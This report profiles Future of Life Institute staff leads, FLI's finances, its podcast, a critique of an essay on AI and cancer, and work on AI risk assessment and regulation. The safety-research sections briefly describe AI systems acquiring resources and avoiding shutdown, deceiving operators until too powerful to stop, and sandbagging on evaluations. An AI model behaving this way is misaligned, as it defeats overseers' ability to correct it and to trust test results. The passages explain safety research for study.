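# Future of Life Institute staff leads: communications, podcast, policy and programs

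## The Future of Life Institute and its staff since 2014

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that campaigns and funds work on extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in March 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. It is best known for a March 2023 open letter that called for AI developers to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

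The founders still make up the board. Staff leads, each employed to run one area, have done much of the work. Ariel Conn, Lucas Perry and Gus Docker have worked on communications and the podcast, and Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program. Richard Mallah, Jessica Cussins Newman and Risto Uuk have worked on AI risk research and on rules for developers. Mark Brakel, Hamza Chaudhry and Anna Hehir deal with governments, national security and weapons.

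### What FLI does

As of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) home page divides the institute's work into four areas. Policy staff do research and lobby in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes their task as connecting experts on a technology with public institutions that have "the legitimacy and means to govern" it. Communications staff make material for the general public and try to recruit people to the cause. Grantmaking funds outside researchers and organisations, and the Futures program works on what good outcomes from technology would look like.

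Three terms recur in this work. AI alignment, the subject of the podcast series that Perry started in 2018, is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. General-purpose AI means models, such as large language models, that can do many kinds of tasks, and it is also a legal category in the European Union's AI Act. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack.

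The balance between the four areas has changed a lot since 2014. In a February 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Aguirre said that FLI began as a more academic group. It funded technical safety research from 2015 and brought together academics, company people and a few policymakers before they regularly talked to one another. Its early public positions against autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons conflicted less directly with the plans of the big AI companies than the 2023 letter did. Since that letter, FLI has done more outright advocacy. Aguirre told Filan that it still wanted a pause in the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and mandatory licences for the most advanced systems, with independent checks before release.

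On 9 July 2026, FLI's *Our people* page still had a passage on the safety research community that seems left over from the older outlook. According to this passage, the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research, which is hard to reconcile with a call for a pause.

### The board and the staff

Aguirre is the only person on both the board and the staff. He has been a director since the early years and is now also president and chief executive. Tegmark chairs the board, Chita-Tegmark is its secretary, and Tallinn and Krakovna are ordinary members. None of FLI's tax returns from 2014 to 2024, collected on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, lists any of the ten staff leads as a director.

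On its *Finances* page, FLI attributes its policy positions to its five directors and "internal FLI teams" together. So when a staff lead argues for a law or treaty, the position is FLI's, and the lead's job title alone does not show who first proposed it. A byline or a record of testimony is better evidence of an individual's role.

Pay no longer separates the two groups either. FLI reported no compensation for any director up to 2020, but in 2022 it paid three of its five directors.

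### From volunteers to a payroll

Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who first ran the organisation, according to FLI's *About us* page. Tegmark wrote in FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) that the team were "almost all volunteers working for free", and presented this to donors as a reason to give, since their money would go to projects instead of administration. The report singled out one volunteer, Mallah, for praise. While working full-time at the company Cambridge Semantics, Mallah went to nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops in a year, helped organise some of them, and wrote what was then FLI's most popular article. The report also lists Conn and Perry, but the list doesn't distinguish core team members from volunteers.

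FLI passed most of its early money on to others. Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research at the start of 2015, and FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 teams that year. Tallinn alone paid for the Puerto Rico conference where Musk's gift was announced to the field. Research grants made up 89% of the $2.9 million that FLI said it spent in 2015, and outreach made up 3%.

FLI needed a different sort of donor to pay people to do its own work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $100,000 for general support. FLI had recently hired someone to write and select news for its website, and its two-person communications staff would cost roughly $150,000 for the year. Open Philanthropy was not sure the news operation would work, because what FLI had published so far did not seem very likely to improve press coverage, though it acknowledged that it was early to judge. It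 kept giving, and the grants listed on its *Future of Life Institute* page for 2017 to 2020 range from $100,000 to $250,000 a year and total $626,000.

FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) lists a core team of six: Conn, Perry, Mallah, Jessica Cussins (later Cussins Newman), Tucker Davey and David Stanley. Four of the ten staff leads were therefore already in place. FLI spent $3 million in 2018, and three quarters of it again went to outside research, this time mostly to ten new teams funded with another $2 million from Musk.

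FLI reported no salaries or wages on its tax returns for 2014 to 2020, although Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for staff. Most likely, FLI engaged its early workers as contractors or another organisation employed them, so the lack of reported salaries does not mean that all of them were unpaid.

FLI was still small in 2020. Its tax returns show that its income fell from $2.4 million in 2019 to $482,000 the next year, and that it ended 2020 with net assets of about $2.4 million.

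### Vitalik Buterin's gift

A donation from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, turned FLI into a sizeable employer. FLI's finances page dates the donation to 2021 and describes it as "large and unconditional", but gives no figure. *AI apocalypse* (2024), a news report reposted on a blog, puts it at $665 million, received in May 2021 in Shiba Inu, a volatile cryptocurrency. *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on the advocacy-group website InfluenceWatch, gives $665.8 million. Both figures are consistent with FLI's 2021 tax return, which lists $670.5 million in contributions. If the higher figure is right, all other donors together gave less than $5 million that year.

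The year of the gift is certain, and its size is nearly certain. But the headline number overstates what FLI could spend, because it values the coins at the time of the gift. FLI recorded a loss of $123.6 million on selling assets in 2021 and closed the year with net assets of $537 million.

A year later, almost none of it was left on FLI's own books. According to FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023, it made $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022 and lost another $150.8 million on investments. Its net assets fell to $11.6 million. Taken alone, these figures make it look as if FLI had given away or lost a fortune in 18 months.

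Accounts for later years suggest otherwise. FLI said that in 2024 it received $85,000 from individual and new donors and covered the rest of its spending, about $17 million, from its endowment. But it started the year with only $1.2 million in net assets, so the endowment must have been held elsewhere. On its tax return for that year, FLI reported $21.1 million in contributions, nearly all of which must have been transfers from wherever the endowment was held.

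FLI's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 record total revenue of $45.4 million, including $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, a related organisation with Aguirre on its board. Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists the foundation's assets as $147.7 million in 2022, the year FLI made its huge outgoing grants. It seems probable that a large part of Buterin's gift went to Lightcone and is now returning to FLI in yearly instalments. However, the published figures do not account for the whole $372.7 million, and some of it may have gone to unrelated charities.

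FLI bases its claim to independence on this arrangement. Buterin has no role in its decisions, it refuses money from big technology companies and from firms trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it did no fundraising in 2025. Few advocacy groups can afford that. But FLI depends on one related foundation for 99% of its revenue, and small donors have almost no influence over what it does. Tallinn is the exception among donors, as he has been on the board since FLI was founded.

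As a result, salaries and wages rose quickly, from about $190,000 in 2021 to $2.1 million in 2022. In 2025 the payroll was $5.0 million, or 11% of the $46.2 million that FLI spent that year. FLI spent more on marketing and communications ($5.8 million) and on grants ($26.7 million). The staff leads of 2026 therefore have larger budgets than Conn and Perry ever had, and a comparison of their achievements has to account for that.

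### Departments and posts in 2026

The *Our people* page of July 2026 lists 38 people, including Aguirre as chief executive. Policy has 20 of them, more than half. Operations and grants has seven, communications six and the Futures program four. FLI's *About us* page still gave a figure of "20+" full-time staff in September 2026, but the standard note beneath old posts such as Chita-Tegmark's *Happy Birthday, FLI!* (2015) gives "35+", which is closer to the list.

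Seven of the ten staff leads were on the July list. Conn, Perry and Cussins Newman had left. FLI gives full dates only for Conn, on its *Ariel Conn* biography page. For the others, the dates below are when a document shows them in a job, not necessarily when they started. The 2016 titles come from Conn, Perry and Mallah's introductions of themselves on a Future of Life Institute podcast looking back on that year. Tax returns help date Brakel's and Javorsky's posts, but they list only directors, officers and the better-paid employees, so someone may have held a post for some time before being listed.

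| Person | Post at FLI | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Ariel Conn | Director of Media and Communications | 2015–2019 |
| Lucas Perry | Project Coordinator; podcast host | With FLI by 2015; coordinator in 2016; host from April 2018; end unknown |
| Gus Docker | Podcast Host and Director | Start unknown; in post July 2026 |
| Emilia Javorsky | Director, Futures Program | Start unknown; in post by 2023 and in July 2026 |
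| Richard Mallah | Director of AI Projects; later Principal AI Safety Strategist | Volunteer in 2015; director by the end of 2016; strategist in July 2026; date of change unknown |
| Jessica Cussins Newman | AI policy work; exact title unknown | On the core team in 2018; start and end unknown |
| Risto Uuk | Head of European Policy and Research | Start unknown; in post July 2026 |
| Mark Brakel | Director of Policy; later Global Director of Policy | Start unknown; director by 2022; global director in July 2026; date of change unknown |
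| Hamza Chaudhry | AI and National Security Lead | Start unknown; in post July 2026 |
| Anna Hehir | Head of Military AI Governance | Start unknown; in post July 2026 |

Perry was still hosting the podcast at the end of 2019, when the core team introduced itself on the year-end episode from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) records that the podcast relaunched in 2022, but the relaunch alone doesn't establish when Docker arrived. Cussins Newman is listed under AI policy because FLI's *December 2018 Newsletter* credits her with a reference guide to AI policies around the world. She later led the AI Security Initiative, a research program at the University of California, Berkeley.

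Several other people hold posts that are easy to confuse with these. Ben Cumming directs communications, the department Conn once headed, while Docker runs the podcast. Michael Kleinman is head of US policy. Landon Klein directed US policy in 2023 and 2024, and before that Jared Brown was director of US and international policy. Brown was the only employee below board level whom FLI named in its return for 2021. Brakel's remit is global, but someone else has led work on American legislation for most of that time. Ann Deer leads engagement with the United Nations, which is closely related to Hehir's work for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jason Van Beek is chief government affairs officer.

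Besides holding a post at FLI, Mallah leads the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), which the Future of Life Foundation helped to launch. The Foundation is a sister organisation of FLI that sets up new nonprofits. FLI pays some payroll and other costs for its sister organisations, which reimburse it. At the end of 2025, the Foundation owed FLI $959,000 for these costs.

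## Communications, the podcast and the Futures program: Conn, Perry, Docker and Javorsky

### Conn and the early podcasts

Ariel Conn earned a degree in English, worked in advertising and marketing for a few years, then went back to university to study physics and geophysics. At the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Conn handled media and outreach and gave some advice on weapons policy. In a profile on the FLI site, Conn complained that the institute covered so many issues that it was impossible to keep up.

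Conn also hosted a monthly podcast and used it to argue that people outside AI research should have a say in how the technology develops. In the Future of Life Institute's *Mission AI* (2018), Conn interviewed Charlie Oliver, who ran public events about new technologies, and Randi Williams, who studied how children deal with AI at the MIT Media Lab. Conn asked which was harder, educating the public or getting researchers to understand the effects of their work. Oliver described an event the previous December, where a co-creator of IBM's Watson question-answering system explained to emergency responders, doctors and drug treatment staff how algorithms could make decisions about opioid addiction. People stood up and shouted, the speaker kept talking, and Oliver had to pull him off the stage. Though only one anecdote, it supports Conn's view that researchers needed these conversations as much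 as the public did.

Conn's biggest podcast project was about climate change. CSER's *Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat* (2019) records that Conn interviewed two Cambridge researchers in August 2019 about whether climate change could threaten human survival. A separate series, Not Cool, started on 3 September. Conn had expected to talk to five or six scientists and release one episode a week for a few weeks that summer. Instead, *FLI September, 2019 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2019) announced episodes every Tuesday and Thursday, on subjects from tipping points to geoengineering and national security.

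Not Cool ended on 27 November 2019. In the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Not Cool Epilogue* (2019), Conn counted "31 experts and 26 episodes". FLI's podcast page lists 27 episodes, probably because it includes either the trailer or the epilogue. Conn concluded that technical alternatives to most fossil fuels already existed, but that the political will to use them was missing. The directory Play Podcasts lists 55 FLI episodes for 2019, more than for any other year, and about half of them belong to Not Cool.

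Conn left FLI that year. According to the biography on FLI's site, Conn founded Mag10 Media, which works to improve science communication.

### Perry and the AI Alignment Podcast

Lucas Perry studied philosophy at Boston College and went straight into work on extreme risks. Long Now Boston's *Lucas Perry* lists his work organising the Beneficial AI 2017 conference, making AI safety grants and campaigning for investors to divest from nuclear weapons. Conn interviewed Perry and FLI founder Meia Chita-Tegmark in Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics And The Value Alignment Problem*. They discussed how to align AI with human values when people disagree about values.

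Perry put that question to specialists on his own series, the AI Alignment Podcast, which ran separately from Conn's monthly show for 29 episodes from 2018 to 2020. FLI described alignment as a problem for many disciplines, and the guest list reflects this. Podm8 lists an August 2019 interview with Jeffrey Ding about China's AI ambitions and an October interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the book *Human Compatible*.

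One of the more technical episodes, with the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, came between the two. It covered how an AI system could work out what a person wants and express it as a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes so that the system can pick the best. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system observes what people do and infers the goals that would explain it. But behaviour is ambiguous, since a smoker who lights another cigarette may want it or may be trying and failing to quit.

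In Kumar's summary, Armstrong proposes that the AI do most of the inference, working from assumptions and definitions that people supply. The system first identifies partial preferences, which are limited comparisons that a person makes between situations, and then combines them into what Armstrong calls an "adequate" utility function. Combining them is hard because people's partial preferences contradict one another, and any rule for settling the contradictions already favours some values over others. The method therefore moves the philosophical problem into the design of that rule, where researchers can at least examine it. Perry and Armstrong also discussed how to estimate the function in practice and whether the work could help other alignment methods.

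The podcast was made for patient listeners. At the end of 2025, FLI's podcast page still carried listener reviews praising Perry by name, although Gus Docker had taken over as host.

### The podcast under Docker

Docker has a background in philosophy and computer science from the University of Copenhagen, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast site. The podcast now covers much more than alignment research. Play Podcasts lists 269 episodes from 2015 to 2026, and Not Cool and the AI Alignment Podcast together make up about a fifth of them.

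The podcast's subjects have also changed under Docker. Blubrry's *Future of Life Institute Podcast* lists episodes from spring 2024 on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goals of superintelligent systems and nuclear war. The July and August 2025 episodes in PodcastAI's *Future of Life Institute Podcast* are nearly all about how AGI would affect the world, with titles about AI replacing people or helping to overthrow governments. By mid-2026, three of the 12 latest episodes on the Future of Life Institute's site were about AI companions, emotional attachment or the family. In October, Docker's guests included Sherry Turkle, who discussed machines that seek people's attachment.

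One example is the interview of 5 March 2026 with Zak Stein, who researches child development and education. Stein worries that human-like AI goes further than social media, which competes for people's attention, by exploiting the system through which they bond with one another. The conversation covers AI companions and toys for children, loneliness, the loss of mental skills, and possible remedies in education and product design. This risk comes from products already on sale, and parents can judge it without accepting a forecast about superintelligence. The change of subject probably also helps FLI find new allies.

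Other episodes are closer to campaigning. On 20 February 2026, Docker interviewed Andrea Miotti, founder of Control AI, a nonprofit that wants a global ban on AI able to outsmart and overpower humans. Miotti compared AI companies' lobbying with the tobacco industry's and argued that regulation would come once lawmakers and the public understood the danger. They also discussed controls on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build more capable successors. Miotti's case depends on whether competing countries and companies would all obey a ban, and one chapter of the episode covers these race dynamics. The show notes on FLI's feed link to Control AI's tools for contacting lawmakers, and the link is tagged to show that visitors came from FLI's podcast.

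A newspaper would not normally direct its readers to lobby for an interviewee's cause. The podcast's standard description discloses FLI's advocacy at the United Nations, in the US government and in EU institutions. But disclosure doesn't make the host independent of the guest, especially when the guest is a colleague. Of the 12 episodes on the site in mid-2026, one was an interview with FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, one was an interview with Emilia Javorsky and one was a reading of Javorsky's essay on AI and cancer. Chita-Tegmark, who is on the board, appeared in October. Interviewing colleagues is an old practice at FLI, where Conn earlier interviewed Perry and Chita-Tegmark.

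FLI's long interviews let guests set out their arguments in full, which makes them a good record of what people in this field think. They are weaker evidence that the guests are right, and listeners need other sources to check Miotti's or Javorsky's claims.

### The Futures program

Javorsky trained as a physician-scientist and worked on new medical technologies before directing the Futures program, and also took part in FLI's early work on autonomous weapons. The program began in 2023, according to Future of Life Institute's *Futures*. Its staff use storytelling, scenario planning and forecasting to explore possible futures, then try to work out which policies and institutions would lead to the good ones. FLI does this because it thinks warnings of dystopia are common and plausible hopeful visions are rare. In July 2024 the program announced 16 grants for research on using AI safely to solve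 specific, hard problems.

FLI's project on the distribution of power addresses the risk that advanced AI could leave control and wealth in very few hands. The institute has offered grants for work on this problem, and favours competitive markets, resilient institutions and systems that share the benefits widely. This concern differs from the one behind Perry's podcast, because an AI system could be perfectly aligned with its owner's wishes and still concentrate power further.

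Most people in the world take part in a traditional religion, yet religious views are largely absent from strategic discussions of AI. The project on traditional religions responds to this gap, and in 2024 it published Hindu, Jewish and Islamic perspectives. The Hindu essay expresses hope that AI will improve human welfare and advance spiritual evolution. The Islamic essay calls for individuals and communities to keep the option of refusing AI in their infrastructure, products and institutions. This is a concrete political demand that goes beyond the usual discussion of how to make AI safe for its users.

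The program has a US faith liaison, and FLI's November 2026 newsletter reports a visit with Pope Leo XIV. Its work now overlaps with FLI's campaigns. FLI's website lists the Pro-Human Assembly, a 2026 gathering in Washington, as a project of both Communications and Futures.

### Javorsky's argument about cancer

Javorsky's essay of March 2026 is also part of a campaign. AI executives often say that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, will cure cancer. If they are right, slowing AI down would lead to deaths that could have been prevented, which is a serious problem for FLI because it wants a slowdown. FLI published the essay on a dedicated site and released a reading of more than two hours as a podcast. It also ran a competition, announced in *New AI vs Cancer essay meme contest*, with $100 gift cards for people who spread the essay's ideas on social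 media.

Javorsky (2026) argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that data, biological complexity and bad incentives hold up progress against cancer more than a lack of intelligence does. The essay strongly supports narrow AI tools, such as those that read mammograms or predict whether a new compound will be toxic.

The argument opens by noting that medical knowledge, by some estimates, doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, and that there are already more scientists than laboratories can support. Yet in Javorsky's account, cancer mortality and the number of new drugs approved have stayed largely flat. This is the weakest step, because the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States has fallen by about a third since 1991, and Barsouk (2026), in *Outsmarting Cancer*, notes that a smaller share of patients now die of the disease. Javorsky's own example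 is oesophageal cancer, where five-year survival rose from 20% to 21.9% in 14 years, but that is one of the deadliest cancers. Even a flat record would not settle the matter, because more medical knowledge does not mean better reasoning, and a system that reasoned better than any scientist might get more out of existing knowledge.

The argument about data is much stronger. A computer can learn chess by playing against itself because the game has complete rules, but biology has no such rules, so AI has to learn it from measurements. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins because scientists had spent decades filling a shared database with known sequences and structures. Cancer researchers have nothing comparable. Hospitals keep electronic records mainly for billing, and Javorsky says up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate. People more optimistic about AI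 accept much of this. Trey Ideker, who leads a US government-funded cancer program, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make "a massive dent in cancer" within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it.

Drug designers don't need to simulate a whole person, and AlphaFold predicted protein structures without simulating the physics of folding step by step. So the essay's argument gains little from Javorsky's claim that simulating one human being for a week would take the age of the universe, even with graphics processors covering the Earth.

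Cancer is also more varied than researchers once thought. The standard list of its "hallmarks", the abilities that cancer cells acquire, grew from six in 2000 to at least 14 in 2022, and cells within one tumour can go wrong in different ways. Animal tests are a poor guide, since 97% of treatments that cure mice fail in people. Researchers therefore have to test drugs on patients, and cancer trials often have to follow them for five or six years. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Javorsky contrasts this with COVID-19, where symptoms appear within about 10 days of exposure and vaccine developers could draw on a decade of earlier work.

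But *The Roadmap Forward*, the plan that accompanies the essay, partly undercuts the claim that nobody can compress time. It calls for surrogate biomarkers, early measurements that reliably indicate whether a treatment will work, and says they could shorten decade-long trials to a few years. The first gains would come slowly, because researchers would need at least one full cycle of a disease to validate such a marker. More intelligence should still help them find good candidates.

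Javorsky's main example of weak incentives is antibiotics. Doctors use new ones sparingly to prevent resistance, so companies earn little from them. Halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with AI and validated in 2020, is still not available to patients. The example applies poorly to cancer, where companies can charge very high prices. CAR-T therapy, which uses modified immune cells, reaches the market even though it costs more than $400,000. Weak incentives are a real problem for rare cancers, childhood cancers and drugs whose patents have expired, and the roadmap proposes a nonprofit to bring these treatments through approval. Javorsky's point about regulation applies more widely. A drug that works very well for 30% of patients can fail a trial that averages results across all patients.

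The last part of the argument compares funding. The National Cancer Institute had $7.2 billion in 2025, about 1.3% of the $540 billion that the essay projects private markets will spend on building superintelligence in 2026. This compares one public agency with an entire industry's investment, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. Investors who gave up on superintelligence would not necessarily put their money into cancer research.

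### Would more capable AI speed up medicine?

The strongest published case against Javorsky's view is the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He accepts that slow experiments, poor data and human institutions limit what intelligence can do. But he expects AI to work around many of these limits over time by designing experiments and inventing new ways to measure biology, as well as analysing existing data. So a shortage of good data today is not a decisive objection.

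Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only a little. This has some merit. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect it is designed to detect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* disputes Amodei's prediction of one-year trials, arguing that their length depends on practical and biological constraints largely independent of confidence in the drug, such as recruiting 1,000 patients at 10 sites and satisfying unclear regulations. A stronger cancer drug would shorten recruitment, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether the cancer came back.

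Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* accepts that superhuman AI could dramatically improve every researcher's work, from choosing experiments to processing data, but rejects the idea that AI could make up for missing measurements simply by running simulations.

In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, agrees with Javorsky's essay about incentives and the complexity of biology, and calls Amodei's claims about doubling lifespans ridiculous. But he thinks Javorsky plays down how much the right algorithm matters and how far away it is. He quotes David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, who said that models trained on human language are not particularly good at chemistry and biology. Although Marcus is a sceptic, his objection counts against Javorsky's central claim, because if better algorithms would bring cures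 closer, then intelligence is one of the bottlenecks.

Javorsky is right that smarter AI would still have to wait for patients, measurements and regulators, which makes Amodei's timetable doubtful. But the evidence does not show that smarter AI would help only a little. FLI can reasonably say that a pause would not deprive the world of an imminent cure for cancer. A pause might well delay some treatments, though, and anyone arguing for one has to take that delay into account.

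## AI risk research and rules for developers: Mallah, Cussins Newman and Uuk

A pause in AI development would not settle what developers must do before resuming. Richard Mallah, Jessica Cussins Newman and Risto Uuk have worked on that question, Mallah mostly through research, Cussins Newman through voluntary standards and Uuk through European law.

### Mallah's map of AI safety research

Mallah tried to fit all of AI safety research on one map in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). He finished it on 2 January that year as reading for the Beneficial AI 2017 conference. FLI also published an interactive version, *AI Safety Research Landscape*, in which readers can click on a topic to see how it connects to others.

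Mallah borrowed heavily from earlier agendas. Two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and one was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 review by Dario Amodei and colleagues. He sorted the research into five branches. Foundations covers the mathematics and philosophy of rational choice. Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation is checking whether the specification itself was right. Security covers attacks and misuse, and control covers people's ability to oversee, correct or stop a system.

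Many researchers still worry about one problem in the validation branch. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more time and resources, so a capable AI system has a reason to acquire them and to avoid being switched off. One response is to design systems that have little impact on their surroundings, which requires a measure of impact. One option on the map is to penalise a system's influence, meaning its ability to change things, whether or not it uses that ability.

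Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward R for each parcel. Its designers could instead have it maximise R − λE, where E measures how much its available actions could alter the future and λ sets the size of the penalty. Picking up a master key would raise E even if the robot never opened another door, so the robot would take the key only if the job needed it.

Choosing E is difficult. Amodei and colleagues considered "empowerment", which measures in bits how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. They pointed out that a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. Mallah recorded a worse problem: an agent punished for gathering control has an incentive to deceive its operators until it is too powerful to stop. He called for more study and offered no solution.

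The map is now mainly of historical interest. Mallah wrote it before large language models dominated the field, and much of it concerns agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Misuse by people gets one short entry at the end of the security branch. Mallah did not rank the topics and instead recommended a portfolio of approaches, because most of the techniques were still exploratory. That was reasonable in 2017, but it gave funders little help in choosing between them.

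FLI later made a broader map, the *Value Alignment Research Landscape*, which added ethics and governance. Mallah planned a successor with academic and industry partners, through a consortium he directed in 2021. *Updates on FLI's Value Aligment Map*, by a volunteer on the project, describes design documents for an interactive "Body of Knowledge" but no finished update.

### CARMA and the attempt to put numbers on risk

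CARMA, the research centre that Mallah founded and leads, describes his FLI post as part-time. FLI's page *Richard Mallah* also describes the post in the present tense, so the aggregator sites that call him a former FLI strategist are probably wrong.

CARMA is legally a project of Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, a US charity. CARMA has five research programs, on risk assessment, public security, international conflict, the balance between attack and defence, and the control of poorly aligned AI agents. Mallah co-wrote *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which describes six groups of factors that decide whether an AI system helps attackers or defenders more. One group covers the system's raw capability, meaning the range of tasks it can do and how well it does each.

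Mallah's work on risk assessment is more ambitious. He ran risk-management systems at the asset manager BlackRock during the financial crisis, and CARMA's method also comes from outside AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which lists Mallah as fourth author, builds on a technique that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core. The engineers trace the sequences of failures that could cause this damage and estimate how likely each sequence is. They have failure records for many components, such as pumps and valves, but an AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

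CARMA's assessors begin with a structured search for things that could go wrong, covering the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, the tools and connections available to it, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they hold everything else fixed and ask what would become possible if that item reached the highest plausible level for the system. They consider harm from the system's mistakes as well as from its skill at something dangerous.

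Next they turn each threat into a chain of events. In the paper's simplified version, the probability of harm is the product of the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows from the misuse. With invented values of 1 in 2, 1 in 10 and 1 in 50, the result is 1 in 1,000. Test results can inform individual steps. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that as partial evidence for how often attackers would succeed.

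Assessors then place the scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The likelihood bands range from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds of less than one in a trillion. A fixed table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the report card shows the highest level in each area. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate.

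Using the highest score keeps one alarming scenario from being hidden by an average. But examining more scenarios can raise a system's score and never lower it, so a careful review of a fairly safe model could produce a worse score than a hasty review of a dangerous one. Systems can be meaningfully compared only if the assessors searched equally hard. The highest score also doesn't show whether a system has one serious risk or 20.

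The method's best feature is that assessors must write down their assumptions, evidence and doubts for every scenario, so an outsider can challenge a particular step instead of arguing about a single number. Experts from other high-risk industries liked this documentation when they reviewed the framework, and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors' judgement. Their approval suggests that the method is usable, but it is not evidence that its probabilities are accurate. According to *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, CARMA released the accompanying spreadsheet in November 2024 as an alpha version. It was still in early user testing when the paper came out the following April.

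### Cussins Newman and the Berkeley profile

Cussins Newman came to AI risk through government policy. As FLI's AI Policy Specialist, Cussins Newman mainly produced the 2018 guide to national AI policies. Canada published a national AI strategy in 2017, and China, France and Germany followed by the end of 2018, so it was useful to have the policies in one place. A guide like this records what governments have promised, so readers need other evidence of what governments have done.

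Cussins Newman published as Jessica Newman at Berkeley's AI Security Initiative, which began in 2019. That date does not show when the FLI job ended, because the two jobs may have overlapped.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is the Initiative's main guidance for AI developers. It is meant primarily for companies that build the largest and most advanced models. Evaluators, regulators and companies that build products on those models can also use it.

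A "profile" adapts a general standard to a particular setting. This one adapts the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which any organisation can adopt voluntarily. NIST divides risk management into four functions: assigning responsibilities (Govern), identifying risks (Map), testing for them (Measure) and deciding what to do about them (Manage). Barrett and colleagues keep this structure and add instructions for general-purpose models, marking some steps as the minimum that every user should follow.

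A model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Under Govern, a company should take on the tasks for which it has better information or abilities than others in the supply chain. The model's developer would therefore normally test for this risk, rather than a small firm that builds a chatbot on the model. Under Map, staff identify the misuse as foreseeable, judge whether its effects could be catastrophic, and set a threshold for unacceptable risk.

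Under Measure, testers try to get dangerous help out of the model. Version 1.1 of the profile added material on sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could, so a reassuring result may be false. Staff should keep tracking any part of the risk they cannot yet measure. Under Manage, the company chooses safeguards such as independent audits or a gradual release, then decides whether to go ahead. The profile repeats NIST's advice that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the developer can manage them. Finally, the company reports the risks to regulators, users and others affected, but can leave out details that would help an attacker.

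Wisakanto and colleagues object that NIST's voluntary framework and similar international standards "tend to defer to model providers' priorities and values". A company can set a lenient threshold, pass its own test and truthfully say that it followed the process. It can also ignore the standard, which may give it an advantage over its rivals.

Barrett and colleagues have a partial reply. Their minimum steps are stricter than NIST's generic advice, and they hope companies can follow good practice and stay competitive once it becomes normal. Regulators can also use the profile to judge developers, and a companion document links its steps to the EU AI Act. Writing a standard is quicker than passing a law, and lawmakers can borrow from it later. These are good reasons to have the profile, but because it has no penalties, they do little to answer the worry about a company that sees an advantage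 in cutting corners.

Cussins Newman had stopped directing the Initiative by February 2026, when Nada Madkour, a co-author of the profile, was interim director. Madkour later became director. The profile doesn't show more precisely when the change happened, because it lists some affiliations that had already ended. Biographies that still list Cussins Newman as director are out of date.

### Uuk and the EU AI Act

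The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes penalties. Uuk writes the EU AI Act Newsletter, which follows the law's implementation, and FLI runs a website with the Act's text and explanations of it. People who have to comply with the law can use both without sharing FLI's views on AI, although FLI also lobbied on the Act.

FLI's policy team, which Mark Brakel came to direct, asked above all for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI mostly according to its intended use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so without special rules, most of the duties would have fallen on the companies that used it for risky purposes, even when only its developer could fix a fault in the model.

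FLI also wanted the law to address harm to society as a whole. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 work by Brakel for the example that subtle manipulation in political messages could change an election result without violating any individual's rights.

The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models that requires developers of the most capable ones to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack. Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", if the harm can spread widely.

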